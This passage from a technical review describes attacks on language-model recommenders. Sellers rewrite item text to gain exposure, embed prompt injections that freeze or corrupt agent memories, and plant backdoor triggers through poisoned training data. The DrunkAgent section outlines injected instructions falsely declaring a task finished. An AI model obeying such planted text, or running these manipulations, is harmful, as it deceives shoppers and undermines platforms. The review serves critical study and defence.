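Here $f(u,i)$ is the recommender's score for target $i$, $R^{max}_u$ is the highest score for user $u$, and $m$ is a margin of 0.01. The sums run over random samples of users and targets. If a user's top item has a predicted rating of 4.60 stars, a scarf with a predicted rating of 4.20 adds 0.41 to the loss. At 4.50 stars it adds 0.11, and at 4.62 it adds nothing. Training therefore stops raising the scarf's score for users who would already see it first and concentrates on the others.

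This loss is computed from the rewriter's internal representation of the item's text rather than from a description a shopper would read, because gradients don't pass easily through a choice of words. Fine-tuning feeds that representation to the frozen recommender as the item's text vector and adjusts the rewriter to raise the score. The rewriter produces a description only after training, and a different model, SBERT, encodes it for the recommender. Training for a favourable vector therefore doesn't guarantee a favourable description, though the experiments suggest that it often produces one.

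White-box access suits a platform that tests its own system. For attackers without that access, Oh and colleagues train a surrogate on the recommender's outputs for at most 5,000 fake users with 50 interactions each, up to 250,000 in total. This seems to conflict with their threat model, in which the attacker can't inject users or interactions. The attacker must also know what type of recommender the platform uses and, for rating-based systems, have its predicted scores as well as its recommendation lists.

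The victim models were four recommenders that combine text with other information about users and items. The table gives the results for OPT-350M on Amazon books, where 1% of the items, about 100 books, were targets.

| Recommender | Average rank, original text | Rank after white-box attack | Rank after surrogate attack | Targets' share of top-20 places (original → white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
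| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 10.9% → 55.9% |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 8.8% → 18.0% |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 9.1% → 9.0% |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 9.7% → 13.0% |

The effect depends heavily on which recommender is attacked. FDSA relies mainly on item numbers, so new text has less influence on its scores. AMR is trained with small changes to the text vectors, which probably explains why the targets gained no places in its top 20. HybridMF was the easiest to manipulate. The average predicted rating of the targeted books rose only from 4.26 to 4.40 stars, but HybridMF's predicted ratings are so close together that this moved the books up by an average of 177 places.

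These rankings are probably much shorter than a real catalogue. If they covered all of the dataset's roughly 10,000 books, the average book should start near rank 5,000. The actual average is near 550, which implies about 1,100 candidates per user. With around 100 targets among them, chance alone would give the targets about 9% of the top places, close to their share before the attack. So a rewritten book competed with about a thousand others, and it's unclear how many would reach the top 20 of the full catalogue.

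Oh and colleagues also report that the attack leaves the quality of recommendations almost unchanged, because HybridMF's error in predicting ratings was 0.76821 without the attack and 0.76816 with it. But in the same experiment, about 100 rewritten books went from filling two of the twenty places on the average list to filling eleven. Regular customers might notice this change, even though it barely affects an error measure that averages over all the test ratings.

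Results for HybridMF were similar on other data. The targets' average rank improved from 872 to 540 for electronics and from 118 to 74 for films. With a surrogate, it improved to 727 for electronics and 92 for films. Results also depended on the rewriter. POINTER, an older model that must build its text around keywords from the original, worsened the average rank for electronics to 952, even with white-box access.

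A second version, ATR-ICL, shows Llama-2-Chat-7B five or ten descriptions rewritten by ATR-2FT and asks for another in that style, without fine-tuning the model. The prompt can't mention an attack, because the model would probably refuse. Oh and colleagues call this naturally black-box, but someone has to run ATR-2FT first to produce the examples. ATR-ICL's average rank was 615 on electronics, better than the surrogate attack's, and 105 on films, worse than the surrogate attack's.

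ATR-2FT typically added phrases such as "best romance books" and "the highest quality". The rewritten texts had a BERTScore of around 0.8, which means they were close in meaning to the originals, as measured by a language model. ATR-ICL wrote more fluently but often produced an unrelated description. For one book, it apparently confused the author with the main character and described a young woman's journey that wasn't in the original.

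Five people also compared an item's original description with one by ATR-2FT and one by GPT-2, and chose the most realistic. Each person made 20 choices. Of the 100 in total, 32 were for ATR-2FT and 9 for GPT-2, which presumably leaves 59 for the original. ATR-2FT clearly beat GPT-2, a weak competitor, but the evaluators still found the sellers' own text the most realistic most of the time.

### Learning from headlines that rose

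A news article may be stale within a day, so a publisher attacking a recommender can't spend a week testing versions of it. LANCE tests versions of older articles in advance and then rewrites a new article in a single attempt.

In the first stage, the "explorer", GPT-4o, writes 14 versions of an article's title and abstract: five in different styles (humorous or persuasive, for example), three with different sentiments and six from different personas. For 3,000 articles, this comes to 42,000 versions. Zhao and colleagues run these through the recommender and keep a version as a success only if the original ranked outside the top $K$ and the new version ranks inside it. With $K = 50$, a rise from 60th to 20th place counts, while one from 100th to 60th doesn't, because few readers look that far down. A version that fails to improve the rank at all goes into the set of failures. (The paper's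 formula for failures has the inequality the wrong way round, and would select versions that rose.)

In the second stage, the "reflector", Llama-3.1-8B, learns from triplets of an original $t$, a successful version $s^+$ and a failed version $s^-$. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train chatbots on human preferences. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(s^+|t)}{p_{ref}(s^+|t)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(s^-|t)}{p_{ref}(s^-|t)}\right),$$

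where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a version, $p_{ref}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the successful version becomes 20 times as likely as before and the failed one a twentieth as likely, the loss falls to 0.44. The recommender acts only as a judge that sorts the examples, so LANCE never needs its gradients.

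The test used MIND, a dataset of clicks on Microsoft News from November 2019, with 300 target articles from the day after the training period. The attacked models were three news recommenders that encode text with BERT. NAML uses titles and abstracts, while NRMS and LSTUR use titles but not abstracts. Each cell in the table gives the average rank of the target articles, followed by the average number of them in a user's top 50.

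| Text | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21,001 / 0.29 | 20,970 / 0.11 | 20,811 / 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 22,193 / 0.43 | 22,901 / 0.09 | 22,241 / 0.03 |
| ATR-2FT | 20,604 / 0.52 | 21,182 / 0.17 | 21,013 / 0.06 |
| LANCE | 18,125 / 0.79 | 18,677 / 0.41 | 19,375 / 0.08 |

LANCE did best in every column, but an average rank of 18,125 is of no use to a publisher. The second number matters more. On NAML, the 300 target articles shared 0.79 places per user, so the average target reached about 0.26% of users, up from 0.10%. The paper also counts 69% of articles on NAML, 56% on NRMS and 57% on LSTUR as successfully boosted, so a large minority gained nothing even though LANCE had trained on the same recommender.

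LANCE's margin over ATR-2FT is partly due to its larger language model. Zhao and colleagues ran ATR-2FT with its usual 350-million-parameter model and LANCE with one more than 20 times as large. In *PACT*, which trains recommenders to resist such rewrites, Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026) gave both attacks the same newer model, Gemma 4 E4B, and let them change only headlines. Against undefended recommenders, ATR-2FT moved the average target up by 1,215 places on NAML, 1,789 on NRMS and 672 on LSTUR, while LANCE moved it up by 1,444, 2,275 and 959. LANCE was still ahead, but ATR-2FT now worked on all three recommenders, after failing on two of them in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

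In the same rerun, Chen and colleagues also had a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, rewrite the headlines from a prompt alone. This barely improved the target articles' average rank on NRMS and worsened it on LSTUR and NAML. But on NRMS, a user's top 50 then contained an average of 0.395 target articles, compared with 0.337 after ATR-2FT and 0.315 after LANCE. Prompting also produced the most exposure on LSTUR, and LANCE was ahead only on NAML, by 0.134 to 0.124. Most of the places the trained attacks gained must therefore have been too far down the ranking for users to notice. The larger model may account for some of this, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about results reported only as average ranks.

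In the original LANCE tests, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o popular articles from the same category to imitate, a simplified version of TextSimu's approach. The articles still ranked worse on average with the rewritten text than with the original. The researchers suggest that popular news topics change too fast to copy.

LANCE rewriters trained on one recommender also worked on others, though how much of their effect they lost varied. A rewriter trained on LSTUR moved articles up by 983 places on NAML, about a third of the 2,876 places achieved by training on NAML directly. A rewriter trained on NAML did almost as well on LSTUR as one trained on LSTUR itself. Transferring between these recommenders is easier than attacking an unknown platform, because all three use the same BERT encoder and were trained on the same click data.

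Zhao and colleagues found more successes among negative and neutral versions than among positive ones. They say positive wording works better in shopping, but the praise that Zhang and colleagues added to product titles in 2024 mostly lowered exposure on RecFormer. Zhao and colleagues attribute the news result to bad news arousing curiosity and attracting clicks. Their experiment involved no clicks, so the effect could only come from recommenders that had learned from past clicks to favour such wording. The result is also a count of successes, so it may reflect GPT-4o having written fewer positive versions of the news.

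### When a better headline becomes an attack

LANCE defines an attack as a rewrite that aims to increase an article's exposure while keeping its content similar. An editor who tries two honest headlines and keeps the more successful one would be an attacker under this definition. Oh and colleagues object that sellers gain revenue without improving the product, but the same is true of most advertising. Wang and colleagues describe the attacker as writing *untrue* text, and the survey by Hou and colleagues uses the same word. By that standard, a truthful headline is ordinary marketing, however much it increases exposure.

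Chen and colleagues argue that even a rewrite that keeps every fact can gain exposure it shouldn't have, because a story's relevance to a reader depends on its content. In their view, a recommender should therefore give both wordings the same score. But readers also have preferences about style, as they partly concede. A clearer text can also correct a recommender's mistake. If a wool scarf's title doesn't mention wool, adding the word should raise the scarf's score for people who buy wool, which benefits them.

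There is some evidence that ATR-2FT and LANCE do more than write clearly. GPT-4o's prompted rewrites lowered the average rank on all three news recommenders. GPT-4's book descriptions changed the average rank by between 37 places down and 29 up, while white-box ATR-2FT gained between 36 and 177. Still, a recommender that learned from clicks may favour certain wording because readers liked it, so a gain from such wording may be deserved. Testing this would require measuring whether people who see an item only because of its new text click on it, buy it and keep it as often as others do. None of these experiments measured this with real readers or customers.

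False claims are easier to judge because they mislead the buyer regardless of their effect on the ranking, but the papers do little to check for them.

| Work | Checks on the rewritten text | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues (ATR-2FT) | Similarity and fluency scores, and five people's judgements of realism | A realistic description of a feature the product lacks |
| Wang and colleagues (TextSimu) | One worked example, with no measure of fluency or accuracy | Claims copied from a competitor |
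| Zhao and colleagues (LANCE) | An instruction to keep the core information, similarity and fluency scores, and a comparison by GPT-4o | A small change in wording that alters the claim |
| Chen and colleagues (reruns for PACT) | An instruction to preserve facts and certainty | Anything the model changes despite the instruction |

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions contain invented details, but say hallucination is "less relevant" to an attacker whose aim is promotion. That fairly describes the attacker's motives, but because of the invented details, their results can't show how much promotion an honest seller could get from the method.

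LANCE scores well on fluency. On NAML, its rewrites had a perplexity of 80, against 144 for the originals and 180 for ATR-2FT. Their BERTScore was 0.65, about the same as for GPT-4o's ordinary rewrites. In the test of meaning, GPT-4o chose whether a LANCE rewrite, an ATR-2FT rewrite or a random article from the same category best preserved the original. It chose LANCE's most often, but this doesn't show that LANCE's rewrites were accurate, because the test only compared the three options. GPT-4o also wrote LANCE's training examples, so its choices may be biased toward that style.

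Similarity scores can miss changes in meaning, as the paper's own example shows. The original headline is "New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health", and the rewritten one is "New Discovery: Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" Both are about coffee and hearts, so their similarity score would probably be fairly high. But the rewrite is inaccurate because it drops "moderate" and changes "may benefit" to "can save".

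When building the training data for their defence, Chen and colleagues check each rewrite for changes to the original's names, events, quantities, dates and attribution. They don't check the headlines in their main tests this way, so some of the gains in their reruns may also come from altered facts. Comparing the gains of rewrites that pass such a check with those of rewrites that fail would show how much exposure depends on false or exaggerated claims.

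The same sentence can be true or false depending on who is selling. In their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Filandrianos and colleagues that adds lines such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to descriptions, which could be true of a bestseller. A platform that has the sales figures could check the claim, but not by automatically comparing the old and new text.

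Faithfulness to the original can even help an attacker. *From Enhancement to Exploitation* (Zhao, 2025), the doctoral thesis by LANCE's first author, describes BALANCE, a follow-up method that rewrites news while preserving its political orientation as left, centre or right. The thesis argues that this makes the attack stealthier, because readers and platforms are more likely to notice or ignore an article whose slant has changed.

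## Item text aimed at recommenders that keep a memory

TextSimu, ATR-2FT and LANCE attack recommenders that use an item's text as the seller wrote it. Some newer recommenders use the seller's text only as a starting point. They store a written description of each user and each item, called a memory, which a language model rewrites as people buy things. The rewriting may erase the seller's wording after a few purchases, but any wording that survives can also end up in the memories of users and other items.

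### How the memories change

*AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou et al., 2023) introduced the design that most of these attacks target. It gives every user and every item an "agent", which consists of a memory and some prompts for a shared language model whose parameters never change. An item's memory starts as its title and category. A user's memory starts as a general statement, such as "I enjoy listening to CDs", and the system keeps older versions of the user's memory in a searchable long-term memory.

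The system learns by replaying real purchases. In the paper's example, a user bought *Highway to Hell*. The system asks the user agent to choose between it and a popular CD the user didn't buy, *The Very Best of Prince*. The user's memory mentions both guitar rock and dance pop, and the agent picks the Prince CD. The system then reports the mistake and has the model rewrite two memories. The user's memory now includes a dislike of pop, and the memory of *Highway to Hell* describes it as a good fit for fans of energetic guitar music. The system leaves the Prince CD's memory unchanged because the model tended to exaggerate the faults of rejected items.

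To make recommendations, the system puts the user's memory and the candidate items' memories into a prompt and asks the model to rank the items. The rewritten memory of *Highway to Hell* therefore affects every later ranking in which the CD is a candidate. When someone else buys the CD, the model also receives the CD's memory as input when it rewrites that person's memory. AgentCF does this to imitate collaborative filtering, but it also lets one altered description influence recommendations of other items.

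### DrunkAgent's two parts

Yang and colleagues published a paper in March 2025 that they retitled *DrunkAgent* in a later revision. It describes a promotion attack by a seller who can edit only an item's description. She has no access to the platform's model and doesn't query it. Instead, she uses public data and a surrogate, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which she prompts to act as a recommender. The description she publishes combines promotional text with instructions to the platform's model.

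To write the promotional text, she gives the surrogate a generic user, a set of popular items and the target, which comes last. GPT-4 adds details to the popular items' descriptions so that they are strong competitors. It also writes ten candidate descriptions of the target. The program scores each candidate $\tilde m$ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\tilde m) = -\log p(\tilde R_t \mid \tilde X_t \oplus \tilde m),$$

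where $\tilde X_t$ is the rest of the prompt, $\oplus$ joins two texts, and $\tilde R_t$ is the beginning of an answer that ranks the target first. This requires output probabilities, which the attacker can read from her own copy of Llama.

The search runs for up to 20 rounds. Each round keeps the five best candidates and draws another five at random, favouring those with a low loss. A candidate with a loss of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a loss of 2. The program cuts the five drawn candidates at random points and swaps pieces between them, and GPT-4 then polishes the result and adds new wording. The method is closer to the genetic algorithm that Ning and colleagues used as a baseline than to a greedy search, which is what the paper calls it.

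The embedded instructions are a prompt injection, text that the platform treats as data but the model may follow as commands. They falsely state that the model's current task is finished, then give it a new task of returning only the promotional text. When the system prompts the model for an updated memory after a purchase, the model repeats the seller's text instead of describing what the buyer liked. The program tries different arrangements of the instructions on the surrogate until one has this effect.

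Yang and colleagues describe their victims as "totally different" from the surrogate, which seems too strong. The underlying models differ, but the published prompts for both call for a ranking of ten items, put the target last and prescribe the same opening words for the answer. A real seller would have to guess these details.

### Results on three versions of AgentCF

The victim recommenders were the basic AgentCF, a version that also searches the user's long-term memory (AgentRAG), and one that adds the user's purchase history (AgentSEQ). All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tests used samples of 98 to 100 users from Amazon data on CDs, office products and musical instruments. The baselines were the six attacks from 2024, applied to descriptions.

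The table gives the share of users for whom the target ranked first among ten items. The paper calls this exposure rate a hit ratio.

| Victim | Products | Original | Best baseline | DrunkAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | CDs | 5% | 8% | 40% |
| AgentCF | Office products | 3% | 6% | 24% |
| AgentCF | Musical instruments | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| AgentRAG | CDs | 5% | 6% | 31% |
| AgentRAG | Office products | 5% | 8% | 18% |
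| AgentRAG | Musical instruments | 2% | 2% | 13% |
| AgentSEQ | CDs | 4% | 16% | 49% |
| AgentSEQ | Office products | 3% | 12% | 14% |
| AgentSEQ | Musical instruments | 1% | 5% | 14% |

DrunkAgent did best in all nine tests, though its lead on AgentSEQ for office products was two users. The gains look smaller across the top three places. For musical instruments on AgentSEQ, the target was in the top three for 11 of 97 users before the attack and 15 after it, while added praise and a GPT-3.5 rewrite each reached 14. When DrunkAgent worked, it usually put the target first. On AgentCF, 40 of 99 users had the target CD in first place, and only three more had it second or third.

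The original figures are also unusually low. A random order would put the target first for 10% of users, but on AgentCF it came first for only half that share of CD buyers. This is probably because the prompt listed the target last, and the AgentCF paper notes that language models favour items near the top of a list. Part of DrunkAgent's gain therefore comes from overcoming a disadvantage that the experiment created.

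A larger problem is that the target was always one of the ten candidates. The full CD dataset has 73,713 items, and a shop would need another program to narrow these down before a language model could rank them. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) raises this issue for injected product text in general, because earlier tests gave the model all the candidates at once. If a CD reached the final ten for 1% of users and ranked first for 40% of those users, it would rank first for 0.4% of all users.

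The attack transferred from Llama 3 to GPT-3.5 without any queries to the victim, and it did so better than the 2024 title edits transferred between different kinds of recommender. But the three victims share a model and a memory design, so the three tests cover only one case of transfer. Yang and colleagues also pasted the text into the descriptions of other, randomly chosen items and report that it worked there too. This makes the attack easy to reuse, but text general enough to fit any CD can't give much detail about a particular one.

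### One purchase

The experiments barely test how long the corruption lasts. The published rates imply 99, 98 and 97 test users, in each case one fewer than the sample size. The tests covered only people who hadn't yet interacted with the target item, so it seems exactly one person in each sample had. If so, the target's memory only had to survive the updates from a single purchase.

Yang and colleagues report that the instructions blocked the update in 100% of cases, even with 20 rewriting rounds per purchase instead of 2. However, repeated rewriting after one purchase differs from twenty purchases by people with different tastes. It is also unclear how the protection would carry over to later updates. Taken literally, the instructions make the model return the promotional text without the instructions, so the next update should proceed normally unless the system supplies the full description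 again.

### Corrupted memory or promotional wording

Yang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the attack separately on AgentCF. The table shows their rates converted into the number of users for whom the target ranked first.

| Description | CDs (99 users) | Office products (98) | Musical instruments (97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Refined promotional text, no instructions | 7 | 6 | 3 |
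| Instructions, promotional text not refined | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Full DrunkAgent | 40 | 24 | 22 |

Promotional wording had almost no effect without the instructions. It gained two users for CDs and three for office products, and lost one for musical instruments. This fits the weak results of the baselines, which also changed the wording but not the memory updates.

The instructions had more effect, but not on every dataset. They produced just under half of the full attack's gain for office products and about three fifths of it for musical instruments when used with GPT-4's first drafts instead of the refined text. For CDs, they gained only three users. The paper says that removing the search "moderately" reduces the attack's performance, but for CDs the attack lost 32 users without it, nearly as many as it lost without the instructions. The two parts seem to have worked only in combination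 for CDs.

None of these versions fully isolates memory corruption, because even the unrefined text was an advertisement written by GPT-4. A cleaner test would attach the instructions to the original description, so that the item's memory stayed frozen but contained no new praise. A second test would run the full attack on a system with memory updates switched off. If the target still rose, the instructions would be affecting the ranking directly, and memory would matter less than the paper assumes.

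### Would a shopper notice?

Yang and colleagues altered descriptions because they consider changes to titles too easy to notice. Their main evidence of stealth is that DrunkAgent's text had lower perplexity under GPT-Neo than the baselines' text. The comparison favours DrunkAgent, since several baselines insert typos or stray punctuation into a bare statement of the CD's name and category. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the score covers the instructions or only the promotional text.

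The published instructions contain section markers made of symbols, headings in capital letters, repeated exclamation marks and a bracketed command about what to output. Someone reading about a progressive metal album would see at once that this part was meant for a machine. The seller could avoid this only if the shop passed some field to the model without showing it to customers, and even then the platform could search for such patterns. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAgent*, later built a detector for this general kind of promotional attack.

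Low perplexity may still help an attacker's text get past automatic filters, whatever a person would think of the text. Search Engine Land reports a test on AI research agents in which perplexity filters were more likely to flag ordinary user posts than injected passages, because a language model had written the passages fluently.

In the other test of stealth, the victims' accuracy did not change drastically after the attack. As with the 2024 title edits, this is to be expected when only one item is altered.

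### Claims that spread between memories

DrunkAgent stops the target's memory from changing. In *VirusCascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead try to make the system's own updates spread a seller's claims. Their example is a merchant selling a sleep aid of doubtful value. If the model explains an early purchase by repeating the merchant's claims, those claims enter the item's memory as apparent evidence of what buyers want. They may then pass into the next buyer's memory.

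Before building the attack, Hao and colleagues tested whether claims persist and spread in AgentCF. They created one artificial user whose memory contained four rare phrases, let that user take part in a single round, and then removed the user. Next, they ran four normal rounds with data from 100 real users. About 30 users picked up at least one phrase early enough to be tracked for another round, and 78% of them still had one after that round. The share was similar two and three rounds after a user first picked up a phrase. In a run without the artificial user, the phrases appeared 2% of the time.

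Distance mattered for the spread. Hao and colleagues counted the steps between users through the items they had in common:

| Distance from the artificial user | Users | Share who adopted a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12 | 33.6% |
| Two steps | 25 | 25.8% |
| More than two steps | 63 | 6.7% |

Recommendations also changed most for the closest users, while a control with meaningless content had almost no effect. These tests show how the system can spread a claim, but the researchers wrote directly into a user's memory, which a seller couldn't do.

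The actual attack requires only the access that a seller and ordinary users have. The seller writes a description based on preferences that recur in the public profiles of popular items, and a few fake accounts interact with the target and with well-connected items. The system's own updates then raise the target's ranking without further action by the attacker. Across four datasets, the target reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users, compared with 19.9% for the best competing attack. These results aren't directly comparable with DrunkAgent's, which measure how often the target ranks first among ten items and involve no fake accounts.

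Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied how the spread depends on the system's design. They ran AgentCF on film ratings with Qwen3-235B, a much newer model than GPT-3.5, and put obscure concepts such as "Letterist cinema" into the memories of some agents. The number of other agents with contaminated memories rose quickly and then levelled off. More contact between users and items generally helped the spread, although the pattern was irregular for users. In the main tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of all user and item agents, far more than one seller could manage. The researchers also measured contaminated memories instead of extra recommendations.

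Hu and colleagues expected AgentCF's rewriting to remove part of an injected text. This is compatible with the persistence that Hao and colleagues found, because their 78% figure covers only users who had already picked up a phrase, and most users never did. Getting a claim into a memory may be harder than keeping it there. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that, among language-model agents generally, those that save and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison. *Visual Inception* (2026) uses images to poison the memories of recommender agents.

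### Shopping agents

A shopping agent reads product pages before buying something for a customer, so altered text can affect a purchase even if the agent has no long-term memory. *AgentLAB* (2026) placed persuasive claims in the search results and product pages of a simulated shop. Agents that had chosen close to the cheapest suitable product without the claims then chose products that cost two to three times as much for the same request. In one run, the agent saw a price of $13.71 but bought an Under Armour product for $49.99 after reading that premium goods last three times as long. A filter that looks only for embedded instructions would probably miss these sales claims.

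Rivals can also add text to listings they don't own. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) considers a demotion attack in which a malicious reviewer tries to stop an agent from buying a particular product. The attacker needs only permission to post a review. The researchers used WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products taken from the web, and had GPT-4o write the reviews because WebShop had none.

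Some work has moved closer to commercial systems. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked a shopping agent that uses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which relies on signed records of what a customer has authorised. A merchant hid instructions in a product's metadata to make the agent rank that product first. The signatures stay valid because the attack changes the agent's choice before the agent draws up the record for signing. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, cites a Microsoft security report from February 2026 whose title refers to "the rise of AI Recommendation Poisoning" for profit. That title suggests that companies or criminals have begun to try this outside the laboratory.

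## Altered text and fake histories in the training data

TextFooler and CheatAgent need scores or probabilities that a commercial platform doesn't show its customers, and CheatAgent's word insertions also need access to the prompt. But the platform regularly retrains its recommender on new clicks and current item text, and outsiders supply both. An attacker who gets suitable examples into this data can change the model without seeing the prompt.

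Ordinary shilling with fake clicks barely changed RecFormer's recommendations in 2024. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 therefore add a pattern, such as an odd string in a title or two particular items in a row, that a language model can easily learn from a few fake histories.

### A backdoor in item titles

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model, which behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Ning, Fan and Li, who had all worked on CheatAgent, applied this idea to recommenders in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) and called the attack BadRec. The trigger is a few characters, a word or a sentence added to an item's title. The hidden rule is to recommend any item whose title contains the trigger, regardless of what the user likes.

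To plant the rule, the attacker adds the trigger to several titles and creates fake users. Each fake user has a history of random clicks, or a copy of a real user's history, followed by a choice of an item with the trigger. The histories have little in common, so the trigger is the best clue to the choice. The platform then trains on $n$ real examples and $m$ fake ones with its usual loss:

$$\arg\min_{\Theta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(X_i,Y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(\tilde X_j,\tilde Y_j)\right)$$

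The poisoning rate is $m/(m+n)$, so one fake example for every 99 real ones makes 1%. Ning and colleagues poisoned the training data of LLaRA at this rate. LLaRA is a recommender that combines titles with vectors from a conventional recommender and picks one item from a list of candidates in the prompt. They added the trigger to a randomly chosen candidate and counted how often LLaRA picked it. The table gives the results when the trigger is a few characters at the end of the title.

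| Data | Triggered item picked, clean model | Triggered item picked, poisoned model | Right item picked without a trigger (clean → poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 7.4% | 99.2% | 47.5% → 50.4% |
| MovieLens | 1.1% | 95.7% | 41.1% → 47.4% |
| Steam | 3.0% | 99.5% | 40.5% → 43.9% |

The poisoned model picked the triggered item at least 95.7% of the time with each of the three kinds of trigger, whether the trigger was at the end of the title or at a random place in it.

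Poisoning also improved the ordinary recommendations in 17 of 18 tests, although Ning and colleagues describe accuracy as almost unchanged. Judging from the reported rates, MovieLens had only 95 test users, so the eight extra correct answers there could be luck. But Steam had over a thousand, and accuracy there rose by as much as seven points. Fake clicks shouldn't make a recommender better, so the clean and poisoned models may differ in some other way.

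Because the test put the trigger on a random candidate, the rule evidently applies to items in general. A seller who learns the trigger can add it to a new title and benefit without waiting for more training. Ning and colleagues imagine an employee who plants a trigger and sells it to retailers. But titles are public, so a rival can copy the trigger without paying. The main tests had only one triggered item in each list, so they don't show what happens when several sellers use the trigger. As with DrunkAgent, the trigger also helps only if the item reaches the list of candidates.

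In the tests on TALLRec, the model trained on just 16 examples, and the attacker poisoned one of them. That is about 6%, well above the 1% in the paper's summary. In most settings, the trigger again turned a "no" into a "yes" nearly every time.

An insider, or an outside firm that trains the model for the platform, could add these examples directly to the training data. Anyone else would need enough accounts to produce 1% of the data. The same paper introduces P-Scanner, which detects titles containing a trigger.

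### An attacker who sees only the recommended items

Zhao and colleagues presented PUDA, the Prompt-Unknown Dual-poisoning Attack, at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR in July 2026. In this promotion attack, an outsider with list-only access can see a fifth of the platform's interactions, for example because some customers publish reviews, and runs fake accounts equal in number to 2% of the real users. The "dual" poisoning combines a new title for the target with a set of fake histories.

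She first builds a surrogate. It needs a prompt, and the platform's prompt is secret, so she searches for a substitute. GPT-4o reads pairs of a history and the item the user chose next, and proposes instructions that could lead from one to the other. The program gives each instruction $P_k$ the score

$$\text{score}(P_k)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\left[f\big(S(P_k,s),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $s$ is an observed history, $y$ is the user's real next choice, $S$ is the surrogate, and $f$ is a measure such as the hit ratio.

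The search then works like breeding. Suppose four instructions score 0.06, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.11 (all invented numbers). GPT-4o combines the best two into two new instructions, which score 0.10 and 0.12, and rewrites one of the best at random, which gives 0.08. The program carries the instruction with 0.12 into the next round, so the best score can't fall. If that round produces nothing better, the search ends, so a single unlucky round can stop it early.

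The surrogate is the one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3.2. It trains on the observed interactions and on altered copies of them, in which the program has swapped items, deleted some or kept only part of the sequence. The attacker submits each altered history to the platform once and uses the recommended item as the surrogate's training target for that history. The victim is the larger LLaMA-3.2 recommender from the retests of the 2024 title edits, fine-tuned on all the real interactions. This setup favours the attacker, who would not normally know that her surrogate belongs to the same family as the platform's model.

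The published description is circular at one point. The surrogate scores the candidate prompts, but the formula for training the surrogate already contains the finished prompt. Some earlier version of the surrogate must do the first scoring, but Zhao and colleagues don't specify it.

### Does the search recover the platform's prompt?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that PUDA works by "recovering high-fidelity system instructions". The score gives little support for this, because it measures how well the surrogate predicts real users' choices and involves no comparison with the platform's recommendations.

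Suppose the platform's secret prompt asks for something *unlike* the customer's last purchase, and the surrogate predicts 8% of next purchases correctly with that prompt but 12% with a plain request for the next purchase. The search would rank the plain request higher, even though it isn't the platform's prompt. The platform's recommendations can affect the search only through the surrogate's training, so for any given surrogate, changing the secret prompt wouldn't change any candidate's score.

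So the search finds a prompt that predicts well on the attacker's model. The platform presumably also wants good predictions, so its prompt is likely to be somewhat similar, but many differently worded instructions could predict about equally well.

The experiments do show that the prompt is useful. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement, the overlap between the surrogate's recommendations and the victim's. On all three datasets, PUDA's prompts produced more agreement than those from RLPrompt and APE, two general prompt-search methods. However, two models can agree without having the same instructions, especially after fine-tuning, which can make a model as insensitive to the prompt's wording as P5 was to an added "not".

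Better tests were possible because the experimenters knew the victim's prompt. They could have compared it with the prompt the search found, or trained one surrogate with the true prompt and another with a single generic sentence. If these two surrogates and the one trained with the found prompt all agreed with the victim equally well, the search would be unnecessary.

Agreement was also much lower for the top five items than for the top 50 or 100. Chance explains very little of this difference, since two random lists of 100 from the 4,058 books in the Goodreads data would share only 2.5% of their items. The surrogate seems to learn roughly which items the platform ranks highly, but not their exact order at the top. Agreement rose when the attacker could see 30% of the interactions instead of 10%. An approximate match may well be enough to promote an item, so the attack can succeed even if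 the claim about the prompt is wrong.

### The new title and the fake histories

The revised title imitates the titles of popular items, which the attacker can identify from public statistics, and of items that the surrogate recommends often even though they have few interactions. GPT-4o summarises the vocabulary, structure and tone of these titles, then rewrites the target's title in the same style while keeping its core name.

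This resembles TextSimu, but PUDA also sets two limits on the change. The cosine similarity of the old and new titles' embeddings must be at least 0.9. Of the words that appear in either title, at least 70% must appear in both for beauty products, and at least 30% for books and games, whose titles are shorter.

The published example doesn't meet the second limit. It changes "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The two titles share five of eleven different words, or 0.45. Counting "Water Proof" and "Waterproof" as the same word only raises this to 0.67. This is probably because the program makes a fixed number of attempts and then accepts the best title so far, whether or not it passes. The new title reads well, but it adds a weight and a claim that the pencil is long-wearing, and no step in the method checks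 whether such additions are true.

Each fake history starts with a popular item. The surrogate recommends items to follow it, and the program adds the target items and some of the most popular items to these candidates. It then chooses the candidate $c$ with the highest value of

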